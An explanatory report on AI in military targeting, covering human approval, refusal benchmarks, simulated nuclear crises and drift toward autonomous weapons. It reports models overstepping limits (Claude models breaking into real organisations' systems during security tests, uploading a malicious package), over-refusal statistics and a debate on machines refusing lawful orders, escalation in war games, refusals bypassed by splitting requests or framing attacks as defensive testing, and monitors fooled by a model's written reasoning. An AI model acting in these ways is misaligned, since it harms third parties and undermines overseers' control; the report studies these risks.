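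Spending 20 seconds on each target rather than fifteen minutes would reflect the military's priorities more than a limit on what it could do. An Israeli intelligence office reportedly said in 2023 that a human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation, and an army at war is short of analysts. But fifteen minutes for each of 30,000 people comes to 7,500 hours, which 75 analysts working ten hours a day could finish in ten days. A proper examination could take much longer than fifteen minutes, though.

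### The hearing of September 16, 2026

Oliverio reported that the witnesses who told Congress that human approval may not be enough also warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including Feldstein, an ethics researcher from the University of Massachusetts Boston, and representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch. None represented the Pentagon, so the hearing did not test the warning against the military's account of how it approves targets.

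The warning is well founded as far as it goes. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, also finds that decision-support systems, like autonomous weapons, affect the human role in targeting. But some campaigners draw a much stronger conclusion. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the military kill chain. Its reasons include risks to accountability and of violations of international law, so its case does not depend only on the weakness of human approval. The experiments show that approval can fail badly when people have little to check the AI's advice against, but also that trained people with a clear view of the evidence can resist most wrong advice. This is a reason to set conditions for approval before giving up on it.

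### What approval can still do

The officer who approves a strike is rarely the only person who checks the target, since other staff and lawyers examine it too. Shanahan said that a human review of every site is an absolute requirement for any targeting team, and that extremely sensitive targets may go up to a four-star officer, the secretary of defense or the White House.

These layers catch more mistakes if they use different information. Suppose each of three reviewers catches half of all mistakes. If they work independently, one mistake in eight gets past all three. If they all rely on the same outdated database and so miss the same mistakes, half get past. A lawyer who sees only a database entry reading "missile unit" can confirm that missile units are lawful targets, but can't discover the timber company.

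A military court can try an officer for an unlawful strike, which gives commanders a personal reason to be careful. This works less well when nobody can reconstruct what the officer saw. When asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it was not possible to determine whether it had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. Without records of whether AI was used and what it showed the officer, it is hard to tell whether an officer who blames the machine is right.

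The best argument for AI in targeting is that people make terrible mistakes without it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for urgent attention to the risks but accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy because AI can process information at a scale and speed no human team can match. Shanahan worries about human biases as much as about excessive trust in machines. He would like AI to give analysts back some time for review and to flag problems, such as a public map showing a school at a target's location. Such a warning would strengthen approval, because the officer would see evidence against the target as well as for it.

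Little public evidence shows whether AI reduces errors overall. The Australian Army Research Centre notes that people assume AI labels on a screen make mistakes less likely, but few studies support this. Feldstein compared AI targeting to self-driving cars, which people hold to a higher standard than human drivers. But self-driving companies publish data on their crashes, while he knew of no error rate for targeting in Iran. Shanahan wants the military to compare how people alone, machines alone and the two together performed after each campaign.

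A lower error rate also would not guarantee fewer deaths. If a staff strikes 100 targets without AI and gets 4 per cent wrong, it makes four mistakes, but the same staff would make ten if AI let it strike 1,000 targets with a 1 per cent error rate. The extra strikes may be militarily worthwhile, but civilians would be safer only if commanders spent some of the time saved on checking targets.

A headquarters could fairly easily test whether its officers really check the model's proposals before approving them. During exercises, it could slip known timber lorries into the queue of proposed launchers and count how many the officers approve. Their rejection rate in ordinary work is a poorer measure, because a low rate could mean either that the model is good or that officers aren't checking. Testers could also vary the time limit, show some officers the footage before the model's label, and have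 a commander demand more targets halfway through. If officers caught nine lorries out of ten with five minutes per proposal but only three with one minute, the commander would know how many targets the staff can properly check in a day.

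## Would the models refuse, or go further than they were told?

Frontier models refuse some military requests, but their refusals depend more on the wording of a request than on the legality of the act, so they are a weak safeguard against a strike. Some models have also gone further than their developers intended. In security tests that became public in 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems while treating them as part of an exercise. None of the public tests of refusal or overreach took place in a military operation.

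### How often models refuse

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest refusal rates. US Army veterans, including one who had spent 20 years in the special forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model was likely to refuse. The researchers tested 31 public models and three military ones on these questions. A model "deflected" if it neither refused nor really answered.

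| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| **Grok 4** | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| **DeepSeek R1** | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% |
| **EdgeRunner 20B (military)** | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% |
| **EdgeRunner Medium (military)** | 63.7% | 33.8% | 2.1% |

GPT-5.2 would refuse fewer than 95 per cent of a headquarters' requests, because the veterans deliberately chose test questions that models tend to refuse. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if public ones look unsuitable. But neither point explains why the models differed so much on the same questions. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 42 per cent of them when it answered straight away and 83 per cent when it reasoned first, so a unit could nearly double the model's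 refusals by turning reasoning on.

In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics, and no model refused more than 1.7 per cent of them. The questions were about which rule applies. None involved helping with an attack, and the researchers had checked them for violent content beforehand. Even so, terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seem to have triggered refusals by two of the smaller models.

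The military has good reason to see such refusals as a defect. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that soldiers have to understand terrorist tactics to defend themselves against them, and may need the answer quickly. Johns and colleagues add that refusals tend to cluster around serious questions, such as when forces may engage or how they must treat detainees. If a model refuses to tell an officer whether the rules allow a strike on the truck in the wood, the officer may go ahead without the advice.

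Little is known about how often the versions that developers adapt for government refuse requests. FitzGerald and colleagues did not test Claude Gov or OpenAI's military models, and OpenAI denies ever agreeing to supply models with "minimal refusal rates". The EdgeRunner models give some indication of how adaptation affects refusals. EdgeRunner 20B is an open-weight OpenAI model with extra military training, which barely changed its refusal rate (96.7 per cent, against 97.0 for the original). When EdgeRunner altered the model to suppress refusals, the rate fell to 29 per cent, while its scores on other military tasks dropped by only about 2 per cent on average. A customer who holds a model's weights can therefore remove many of its refusals without making it much less useful.

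### What a refusal responds to

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Refusals depended more on keywords than on legal judgment. Among three leading models, those that refused more did not break the law less, though they should have if they were refusing because they recognised illegal acts. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law of war in 92.0 per cent of the legal tests and refused 8.1 per cent of requests. GPT-5.4 Pro complied in 88.5 per cent and refused 18.4 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied in 85.0 per cent and refused 10.3 per cent.

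*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models would help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, in non-military settings. The models refused 75.4 per cent of 14,650 requests. In most cases they discussed what was wrong with the rule, but usually still refused to help. A model that behaves this way might even refuse to help an officer trying to get round an unlawful standing order.

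Splitting a request into parts gets around a model's trained refusal because the model can judge only the text it receives. Most models would probably refuse to find the launchers in a wood and kill their crews without human approval. But targeting software can have one copy of the model identify the type of vehicle in an image, another estimate how long such vehicles usually stay parked, and a third put a set of coordinates into a standard format. A haulage company could make all three requests, and only the software that combines the answers connects them to a strike. This can happen without anyone trying to trick the model, because engineers routinely divide work this way to make software faster and easier to test.

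Criminals and spies have used the same weakness on purpose. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. According to Anthropic, the attackers had given Claude small tasks that looked innocent and told it the work was defensive testing.

A model that works as an agent also has to judge when to stop and consult a person. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that even if engineers write explicit rules for this, a language model still has to interpret them. If the rule is to ask an officer whenever civilians may be present, the model has to decide whether a parked bicycle is a sign of civilians. An ordinary program that blocks every unsigned strike order does not depend on the model's interpretation.

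### Knowing the law of war and applying it

Models know the law of war fairly well. In the test by Johns and colleagues, average scores ranged from 81 to 95 per cent, with weaker results on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations, such as advice on targeting civilians. It treats the results as evidence that models can detect and reject openly unlawful requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave legal reasons most often, in 80 per cent of its refusals.

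Models do worse when the illegal act is one option within a larger task. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 choosing actions for the countries involved. All three models chose civilian targets. Llama did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini 0.90 times. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as a crisis went on, with the average casualty score per strike rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. GPT-4o chose civilian targets despite having one of the two highest scores in the multiple-choice test, at 95.4 per cent, so a good test result is weak evidence that a model will choose lawful targets.

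Drinkall warns that the study does not predict how models adapted for military use would behave, and the models it tested are now old. The newer models that Li and colleagues tested still broke the law in 8 to 15 per cent of the legal tests. The researchers built those tests around dilemmas such as human shields and military equipment next to protected buildings, so the results do not give an error rate for ordinary targets. Models small enough to fit on a drone did much worse, with violation rates of up to nearly 70 per cent. Asking models to reason before they answered reduced violations, but reasoning takes time and computing power, which are scarce on a drone.

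### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested models' judgment at a much higher level of command. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself. Every turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced its intentions but was free to act differently.

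Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Claude often threatened an all-out nuclear strike but never launched one. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when losing. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. It used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

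*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), published by Payne's own university, King's College London, reports that the models made nuclear threats in 95 per cent of the games. That figure is widely repeated as the rate at which they used nuclear weapons. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts battlefield use at about 75 per cent, which is close to the average of the three models' rates.

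Some of the escalation came from the game itself. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post about the study, objects to its random accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more severe one, never a milder one. This happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, both times by replacing an action GPT-5.2 had chosen. The post is right that these two wars are not evidence that GPT-5.2 was willing to start one. But the accidents altered only nuclear-level choices, so they can't explain why no model made a concession.

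The models' instructions may explain more. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a game in which two nuclear powers with a border dispute kept finding ways to avoid war. When the researchers gave one side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, it escalated to nuclear strikes. League and Dawson don't claim to know which difference from Payne's study mattered, because they ran each version only a few times and their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They also discuss a rival explanation by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who think models escalate because their training texts contain far more about coercion and nuclear war than about de-escalation. Both explanations could be true.

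RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports hundreds of runs with more concrete scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use was usually limited and tended to come when one side was about to lose the conventional fighting. The most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining.

These games provide little evidence about whether a model would mistake a timber lorry for a launcher. A model playing a president may be continuing a familiar kind of story. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic war games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before. The effect of a deadline on GPT-5.2 is more relevant to targeting. Testers who tried a model only on parked launchers might find it cautious, then see it recommend strikes much more readily when a truck is about to drive off. Testers should therefore vary the time limit and the stated objective as well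 as the targets.

### The break-ins during security tests

The best evidence that models can exceed their instructions is four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic published an assessment of them in September 2026. Each began as a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

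In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It had noticed signs that it was acting on real systems, writing at one point that a security check "smells like the REAL internet", but one step later it decided it was probably in a simulation.

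Anthropic then showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1 per cent of its steps. So it could recognise the signs but explained them away once it was pursuing a plan. Further hints that the systems were real changed what the model wrote much more than what it did. It gave up its original route only when the text stated unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to continue.

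Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission, because the company had almost the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic replayed the incident with an added notice that access was not permitted, the share of runs in which the model tried to interact with the company's system fell from about 69 to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining attempts were read-only. An explicit ban from the operator stopped the attempts completely.

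Instructions also quickly became less effective. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September the company also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better, but still caused severe harm in 31 and 33 per cent of runs respectively. They did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was correct in this case.

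Anthropic found no sign that the models had hidden their actions, worked together or pursued goals of their own. The models were trying to finish their task. One, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally made its target unreachable and then tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping.

### When someone calls a strike an exercise

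Suppose a headquarters rehearses with its launcher-hunting system and tells the model that no weapons are connected, but somebody has forgotten to disconnect the rocket battery. The model sends a fire order, and the battery reports that it has fired. A careful person would stop at once, but a model that reasoned as Mythos 5 did might think the report was part of the rehearsal and send the next order. In the PyPI incident, the model treated the real security companies that installed its package as scripted actors. Somebody could also deliberately call a real strike an exercise to make the model less likely to refuse.

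A headquarters therefore shouldn't rely on the model to detect that an exercise has become real. It can physically disconnect the weapons and run a separate program that blocks fire orders. The incidents also suggest easier precautions, such as repeating the limits immediately before each action and giving the model a working way to stop. When Anthropic gave another of the models involved an explicit option to end an impossible task without penalty, the model always used it within four turns of losing its target.

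Using a second model to monitor the first may not be enough. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. A military that uses AI to monitor a targeting system should probably have it check the orders and sensor data without seeing the system's explanations.

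None of this shows that Claude would fire on people if told it was an exercise. The tests instructed the models to attack computers, and a model might act differently if people could die. Anthropic also did not report on Claude Gov. But a correct configuration would not have prevented every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

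### Should a model refuse a lawful order?

Suppose an officer has approved a strike on a truck and a lawyer has agreed that it is lawful. The model then refuses to send the order because the latest image shows two unarmed people beside the truck.

One view is that refusal is a safeguard. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and an army that replaces them with software that always obeys loses that check. The model may also have noticed something that the officer missed, and a short delay does little harm if the truck is parked. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, report a consensus in the small literature on disobedient machines that such machines are necessary.

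The opposing view is that the military loses control of its weapon when a company's training choices block a lawful decision, and that this amounts to the veto the Pentagon accused Anthropic of seeking. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a critic of military AI, likewise told The Intercept that it was "a worrying development" for private corporations to make determinations in war that are ultimately a state's obligations. Refusals triggered by keywords are also hard to predict, and an enemy who learned the keywords could use them as a defence.

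Slavkovik and colleagues accept part of both positions. They accept that machines are sometimes wrong, so operators should be able to reject a refusal, and that a machine that examined every command would be slow. Whether a refusal is a safeguard depends mostly on what can happen after it. If the model openly declines and gives its reason, and the officer can still send the order by radio, the refusal warns the officer and briefly delays the order. If the battery accepts orders only from the model, the model has a veto. A model that secretly sent the wrong coordinates would be out of control even if it saved two innocent people, because nobody could then trust its other coordinates.

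The best arrangement is probably to let the model object, give officers an ordinary way to send the order without it, and record every time an officer overrules it. This doesn't work for missile defence, where there is no time to overrule the model, so a model that might refuse should not be in that system.

Commercial pressure will probably make refusals rarer, whether or not that makes strikes safer. An officer notices every unjustified refusal and can complain to the developer the same day. If the model helps with a strike it should have questioned, the mistake may not be discovered for months, if ever, so developers will hear far more about the refusals.

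## By what steps could a model come to choose and strike targets without authorisation?

A model could come to choose and strike targets without authorisation through a series of small changes, each made for a good reason. No public record shows a frontier model reaching that point. But officers have reportedly approved targets with almost no review, and militaries already field weapons that could choose their own targets if policy allowed it.

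Such drift, as opposed to autonomy that senior officials have authorised, can follow at least six routes.

### One update at a time

Military software tends to take on new functions. Ukraine's Delta grew from a map into a battlefield network "application by application", according to CSIS, and the Pentagon has also widened Maven's purpose. Both systems show how far a program can move from its original purpose, although their governments knew about the changes, so neither is a case of drift.

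A US Department of Defense rule should catch the most dangerous updates if the software counts as part of a weapon system. After a weapon's first operational tests, testers have to check that later changes have not weakened its safety features, and identify any new "operating states". They also use a "state transition matrix", a table of which states the system can move between. A fire order, for example, might be proposed, approved or sent. In role 4, it can go from proposed to approved and from approved to sent. An update that moved the system from role 4 to role 5 would add a transition straight from proposed to sent, and the testing office could then order new tests of the whole system.

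The rules for software in general favour speed. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since September 8, tells teams to treat testing and deployment as "continuous activities, not final gates" and to delegate decisions to "the lowest practical level". This makes sense, because a gate every six months would leave known faults in place for six months. *The DoDs Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* describes an approach in which militaries reprogram weapons within hours or days. The instruction still requires tests and formal evidence before fielding, but its procedures never require a team to check whether an update has made its program part of an autonomous weapon. Directive 3000.09 still applies, but someone on the team has to think to check it. The directive's working group can advise on whether a system needs the senior review, but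 only when a military service or agency asks.

The Pentagon is also inconsistent about what counts as a weapon system. *Software Acquisition*, guidance from DAU, the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers, includes decision-support and command-and-control software in the category. An office could therefore buy targeting software as a weapon system but not treat it as one under the directive. The guidance concerns purchasing, so it doesn't determine whether the directive covers such software, but it would make the office's position awkward to defend.

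### Two years of updates

Take an invented system called Tally, which an army headquarters installs to help find missile launchers.

| Month | Change | Role | What someone should have asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | The model summarises drone reports and radio intercepts on request | 1 | Ordinary software tests |
| **4** | It scans every feed and lists probable launchers | 2 | A test of how often it lists lorries |
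| **9** | It gains access to the artillery database, ranks the launchers and pairs them with batteries | 3 | A ruling on whether Tally is now part of a weapon system |
| **13** | The developer's newer model replaces the old one | 3 | A repeat of the lorry test |
| **16** | Once an officer approves a target, Tally writes and transmits the fire order | 4 | Weapon tests, a legal review and a written reason why no senior review is needed |
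| **19** | One click can approve a whole list | 4 on paper | A check on whether officers still select each target |
| **22** | At night, orders go out after ninety seconds unless an officer objects | 5 | The senior review |
| **24** | The unit sets the delay to zero inside one area | 6 | The senior review, if nobody asked for it at month 22 |

Each of these changes has an understandable reason. At month 9, staff are tired of copying coordinates from one screen to another. At month 16, a typing error has just sent rockets into an empty field, and automatic orders prevent such errors. By month 22, the night shift has only two officers, and an enemy launcher they didn't get to in time has fired on a town.

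The senior review becomes compulsory only at month 22. By then the headquarters has relied on Tally for almost two years, and the change is one number on a settings page, which may not need a software update. If the engineers built in the delay at month 16 and set it to "never", nobody changes any code at month 22, so a test triggered by code changes will not run. The testers could have prevented this at month 16 by listing every transition the settings allow, including those nobody planned to use.

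The difference between roles 4 and 5 could be large in practice. Suppose 60 proposals go unanswered in one night and the model is correct on 95 per cent of them. In role 4 the batteries don't fire at any of the 60 targets, while in role 5 they fire at all of them, including three that are not launchers.

Month 16 is the best time for a thorough review, because by then it has become hard to deny that Tally is part of a weapon system, and the unit is not yet used to approving targets in bulk.

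### Approval that becomes a formality

The person who approves strikes can stop making the decision in practice, even if the software doesn't change. An officer who spent four minutes on each proposal in January may spend eight seconds in June. This triggers no review, because the directive sets no minimum time and Tally still requires the officer's click.

The directive's wording is stricter than its procedures. The US Department of Defense defines target selection as the "identification" of a target or specific group of targets for engagement. If an officer approves forty proposals without reading them, the model alone has identified the targets. On that reading, Tally is already working as an autonomous weapon, but no office checks how fast officers approve proposals.

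People can also use officers' habit of quick approval as an argument for removing the approval step. If officers accept 4,990 of 5,000 proposals, somebody will suggest that their review adds nothing, although they may have stopped reading the proposals. The September instruction requires testers to accept validated "operational telemetry" as evidence if it is realistic enough, and an approval log could easily appear to qualify.

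The main obstacle is that the heads of the regional and functional commands must use weapons in line with their testing, training and approval. If the training requires an officer to watch the footage, approving without watching breaks the rule. But the commander who has to enforce the rule may also be demanding more targets.

This route has the most reported evidence, though none of it is about a frontier model alone. The disputed accounts of twenty-second checks in Gaza describe it directly. The only figures for the war with Iran are average strike rates, which don't show how long anyone looked at a target.

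### A weapon with the wrong label

Some weapons that can already choose and strike targets by themselves are kept semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", as Just Security puts it. In small attack drones, the machine has taken on more of the work over time. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a target after losing their link, but an operator usually flew them until the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators still selected the final groups of targets on their screens. But the drones had enough AI to keep flying without a signal, recognise and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact, so if an operator had skipped the selection, the drone would have been a weapon in role 6.

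The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon leaves room for this. It includes missiles that lock on only after launch, provided that the user's tactics make it likely that the selected target will be the only one in the seeker's view. Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous therefore depends on how people use it. Suppose an officer selects a truck in a wood, and the drone searches within 200 metres of the truck's last position. It will probably find one truck. If somebody widens the search radius to two kilometres because trucks keep driving off, the area becomes a hundred times larger and may contain a dozen trucks. The drone now picks one of them, although its hardware and label haven't changed. If a frontier model plans the flights, it could set the radius.

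The exemption for defending bases could stretch in a similar way. It allows operator-supervised weapons to intercept sudden or massed attacks without a senior review, even when the weapon is not at the base. A model in role 5 that directs guns against incoming drones fits this exemption well. Someone could then add the trucks that launch the drones to its target list. The programme office can argue that trucks are equipment and that the attack has begun. That would be a bad argument, since hitting a truck twenty kilometres away does not intercept anything and the truck has a driver. But the same office makes the first judgment on whether its weapon is exempt.

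It may soon have less time to make it. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) described a memo meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approval process for buying and fielding weapons against drones. Soldiers need such weapons quickly, and faster purchasing doesn't by itself change the exemption.

No public evidence shows an American office mislabelling an autonomous weapon. The closest case abroad is the unresolved dispute over whether the Turkish Kargu-2 attacked people in Libya without an operator's control.

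### A change of policy

The White House order to update Directive 3000.09 could produce either authorised autonomy or drift. If the new text allows a model to strike any launcher inside a set area, and officials examine Tally and approve it for that purpose, Tally's role is authorised. Drift would occur in systems that nobody re-examined.

A looser definition of a "specific target group", for instance, could make Tally's setting at month 24 count as semi-autonomous from the day the definition was signed. Someone would have authorised the new definition, but no one would have considered Tally or its error rate. OpenAI's published weapons clause, which depends on Pentagon policy, would probably loosen on the same day.

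The White House has ordered yearly reviews of the directive, so policy can now also change in smaller steps. The Pentagon can tighten a rule soon after a failure, which is an improvement, but it can also loosen a standard gradually, so that no single revision attracts much attention.

Congress could limit this by putting parts of the directive into law. One version of the defence bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS, but Congress would get those reports only after something had gone wrong. A simpler step would be for the Pentagon to attach to each update a list of the systems it reclassifies. Nobody outside the government can tell whether any system has changed category, because no new text is public.

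### An integrator in the middle

A developer can sell a general model for role 1 and never learn that another company has connected it to weapons. Incompatible software often prevents such connections today. CSIS complains that every drone maker ships control software that works only with its own drones. In May 2026 the US Army brought large contractors and integrators to Fort Carson for Operation Jailbreak, a sprint to make their systems exchange data through open interfaces. Troops would benefit, since a reconnaissance drone from one company could then cue a weapon from another. But open interfaces would also make it much easier to feed a model's target list directly into a drone controller.

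Each part could pass its own checks, and the program that connects them may be a few hundred lines of code with no AI in it. The Department of War encourages offices to reuse software, and officials who authorise it are supposed to accept existing evidence and avoid "redundant assessments". That evidence includes who built the software, what it contains and how secure it is. It does not have to show how often the model mistakes a lorry for a launcher, because a tool that summarised reports never had to tell them apart.

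Scout AI, an American start-up, has demonstrated a complete system of this kind in California. According to the company, a commander states a goal, and its Fury model writes a plan and submits it for approval. Fury then gives instructions in ordinary language to a ground vehicle and several drones, adjusts the plan as the situation changes, and assesses the damage. TechSpot reports that the vehicle drove to its waypoint and released its drones, one of which detonated a charge on an unarmed truck "without real-time human intervention".

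The two accounts are compatible, because the commander's approval came before the mission started. Fury was in role 4 if the plan specified that truck, and in role 6 if the plan was to find and destroy trucks in the area. This is harder to judge because Fury can adjust the plan, so the one it carries out may differ from the one the commander approved. A review would have to establish which changes Fury has to refer back to the commander.

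The demonstration was an experiment that Scout publicised, so it was not drift. But the US Army's 1st Cavalry Division is using technology from Scout and 19 other autonomy companies in training, and expects to take the successful products on its next deployment, in 2027. Someone would have to decide Fury's role before then.

Scout's chief executive, Colby Adcock, told Wired that the company's approach draws on the foundation models of large technology firms, according to TechSpot. Those firms may have little influence over the result, because a developer often can't see what an integrator does with its model. The office that runs the military network is better placed to intervene, because it could refuse to connect a model to a weapon until the owners of both had agreed in writing on the combined system's role.

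### A small model for the last kilometre

Frontier models are too large to run on most drones and too slow for much of what drones do. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a study by the AI governance research institute GovAI, estimates that it will be at least one to three years before models as capable as today's frontier models fit on board most drones. The estimate assumes that current trends continue and covers only whether a model can fit on board, so a model that fits might still be too slow or too unreliable for combat.

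A frontier model can contribute to an onboard weapon much sooner by helping to build it than by running on it. It could write the guidance code, or label 100,000 drone images so that engineers can train a small image classifier on them. The classifier would learn from those labels and pick up the larger model's errors, such as a tendency to confuse certain lorries with launchers. It would not learn to refuse, because it can only output a label and a score. If the frontier developer saw the labelling at all, it would see a customer sorting pictures of lorries, and not the weapon the labels were for.

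The decisive change could then be a single line specifying what the drone does when it loses its link. The first version might have it fly home, and the next might have it attack the best match its classifier can find, so that jamming moves it from role 4 to role 6 in mid-flight. The programme office might describe this as terminal guidance, which a semi-autonomous weapon is allowed to have. That description is accurate if an officer had already selected the target, but not if the classifier selects it.

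The September instruction provides some protection. A person must review and approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record which models helped to generate or test their software. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) notes that developers remain "fully accountable" for such code. But a reviewer can't find the lorry problem by reading a classifier's millions of parameters, because only tests on images of lorries would reveal it.

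Frontier developers also try to prevent this kind of use. According to GovAI, their safeguards hinder drone makers who want help with code for military autonomy, and customers cannot retrain closed models on military data. Switching to an open-weight model avoids both the American developers' safeguards and the limit on retraining, but the best open-weight models are Chinese. Suitable hardware is also easy to find. Nvidia's Jetson chips are the most widely used for this purpose, including in Chinese and Russian systems.

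There is little evidence that any of this has led to unauthorised strikes. The narrow AI on Ukraine's drones and the Chinese military vehicle that uses DeepSeek's models are not examples of an open-weight or derived model selecting targets in combat. A government that deliberately fielded such a weapon would have authorised it.

### What could stop the slide

The testing rules are a stronger obstacle than critics of military AI sometimes acknowledge. A Department of Defense manual (2024) covers operational tests of software-intensive systems and software embedded in other equipment, so it applies to targeting software even if that software is not itself a weapon. A tester who mapped Tally's state transitions would see at once that an order could go out without approval.

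A test mostly shows whether a system works, though, and Tally might work very well in role 6. Somebody still has to realise that a successful test is not permission to use it, and the Pentagon is short of people whose job is to check. Congress's auditors found that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. That office does not conduct the senior review, but the directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy, and three people can't check many programmes.

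Commanders answer for what their units do, but this accountability works best when one person makes one visible decision. Tally's eight changes could easily span three commanders, each of whom inherited the earlier settings. The headquarters could fix much of this problem with little effort by requiring a named officer to sign every change that shortens or removes an approval step. A colonel who has to sign for the ninety-second delay will probably ask whether it is allowed.

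Poor communications also limit autonomy, because a model in a distant data centre can't direct drones it can't reach. But jamming gives militaries a reason to let drones finish their attacks alone.

In peacetime these obstacles would probably stop most systems before role 5. They are likely to fail more often in a war, when staff are tired, the enemy's launchers are firing and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review.

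### The case for authorised autonomy

Some analysts think the greater danger is that the United States moves too slowly. "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture," Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write in the CSIS paper, because Russia learns from every autonomous drone it uses in Ukraine. They also make the moral argument that a lost drone needs no rescue, whereas the operation to rescue the two crew members of an American F-15E lost over Iran in April 2026 involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. They want the military to experiment with autonomy in its own exercises now, review systems' performance after each mission, and learn where they fail as their autonomy expands.

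GovAI is more cautious about the technology. It finds that large general-purpose models have not yet proved reliable in varied conditions, and it advises the US military to keep training large numbers of drone pilots. But it also asks frontier developers to consider giving vetted defence firms coding tools with fewer guardrails and building small models for military buyers. It argues that the military may otherwise end up with less reliable American models or Chinese ones it can't trust. GovAI accepts that speeding up autonomous drones raises valid safety concerns, and wants developers to weigh them against this risk. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the better model going into a properly tested weapon. If a weapon has been mislabelled and lacks approval, a better model mainly makes that less noticeable.

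Authorised autonomy can be fairly limited. Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone chose and bombed a target but relied on a map that a person had drawn. Reviewers can examine a map like that beforehand. Tally also has a boundary at month 24, but someone in the unit typed it into a settings page, and no one outside the unit has looked at it.

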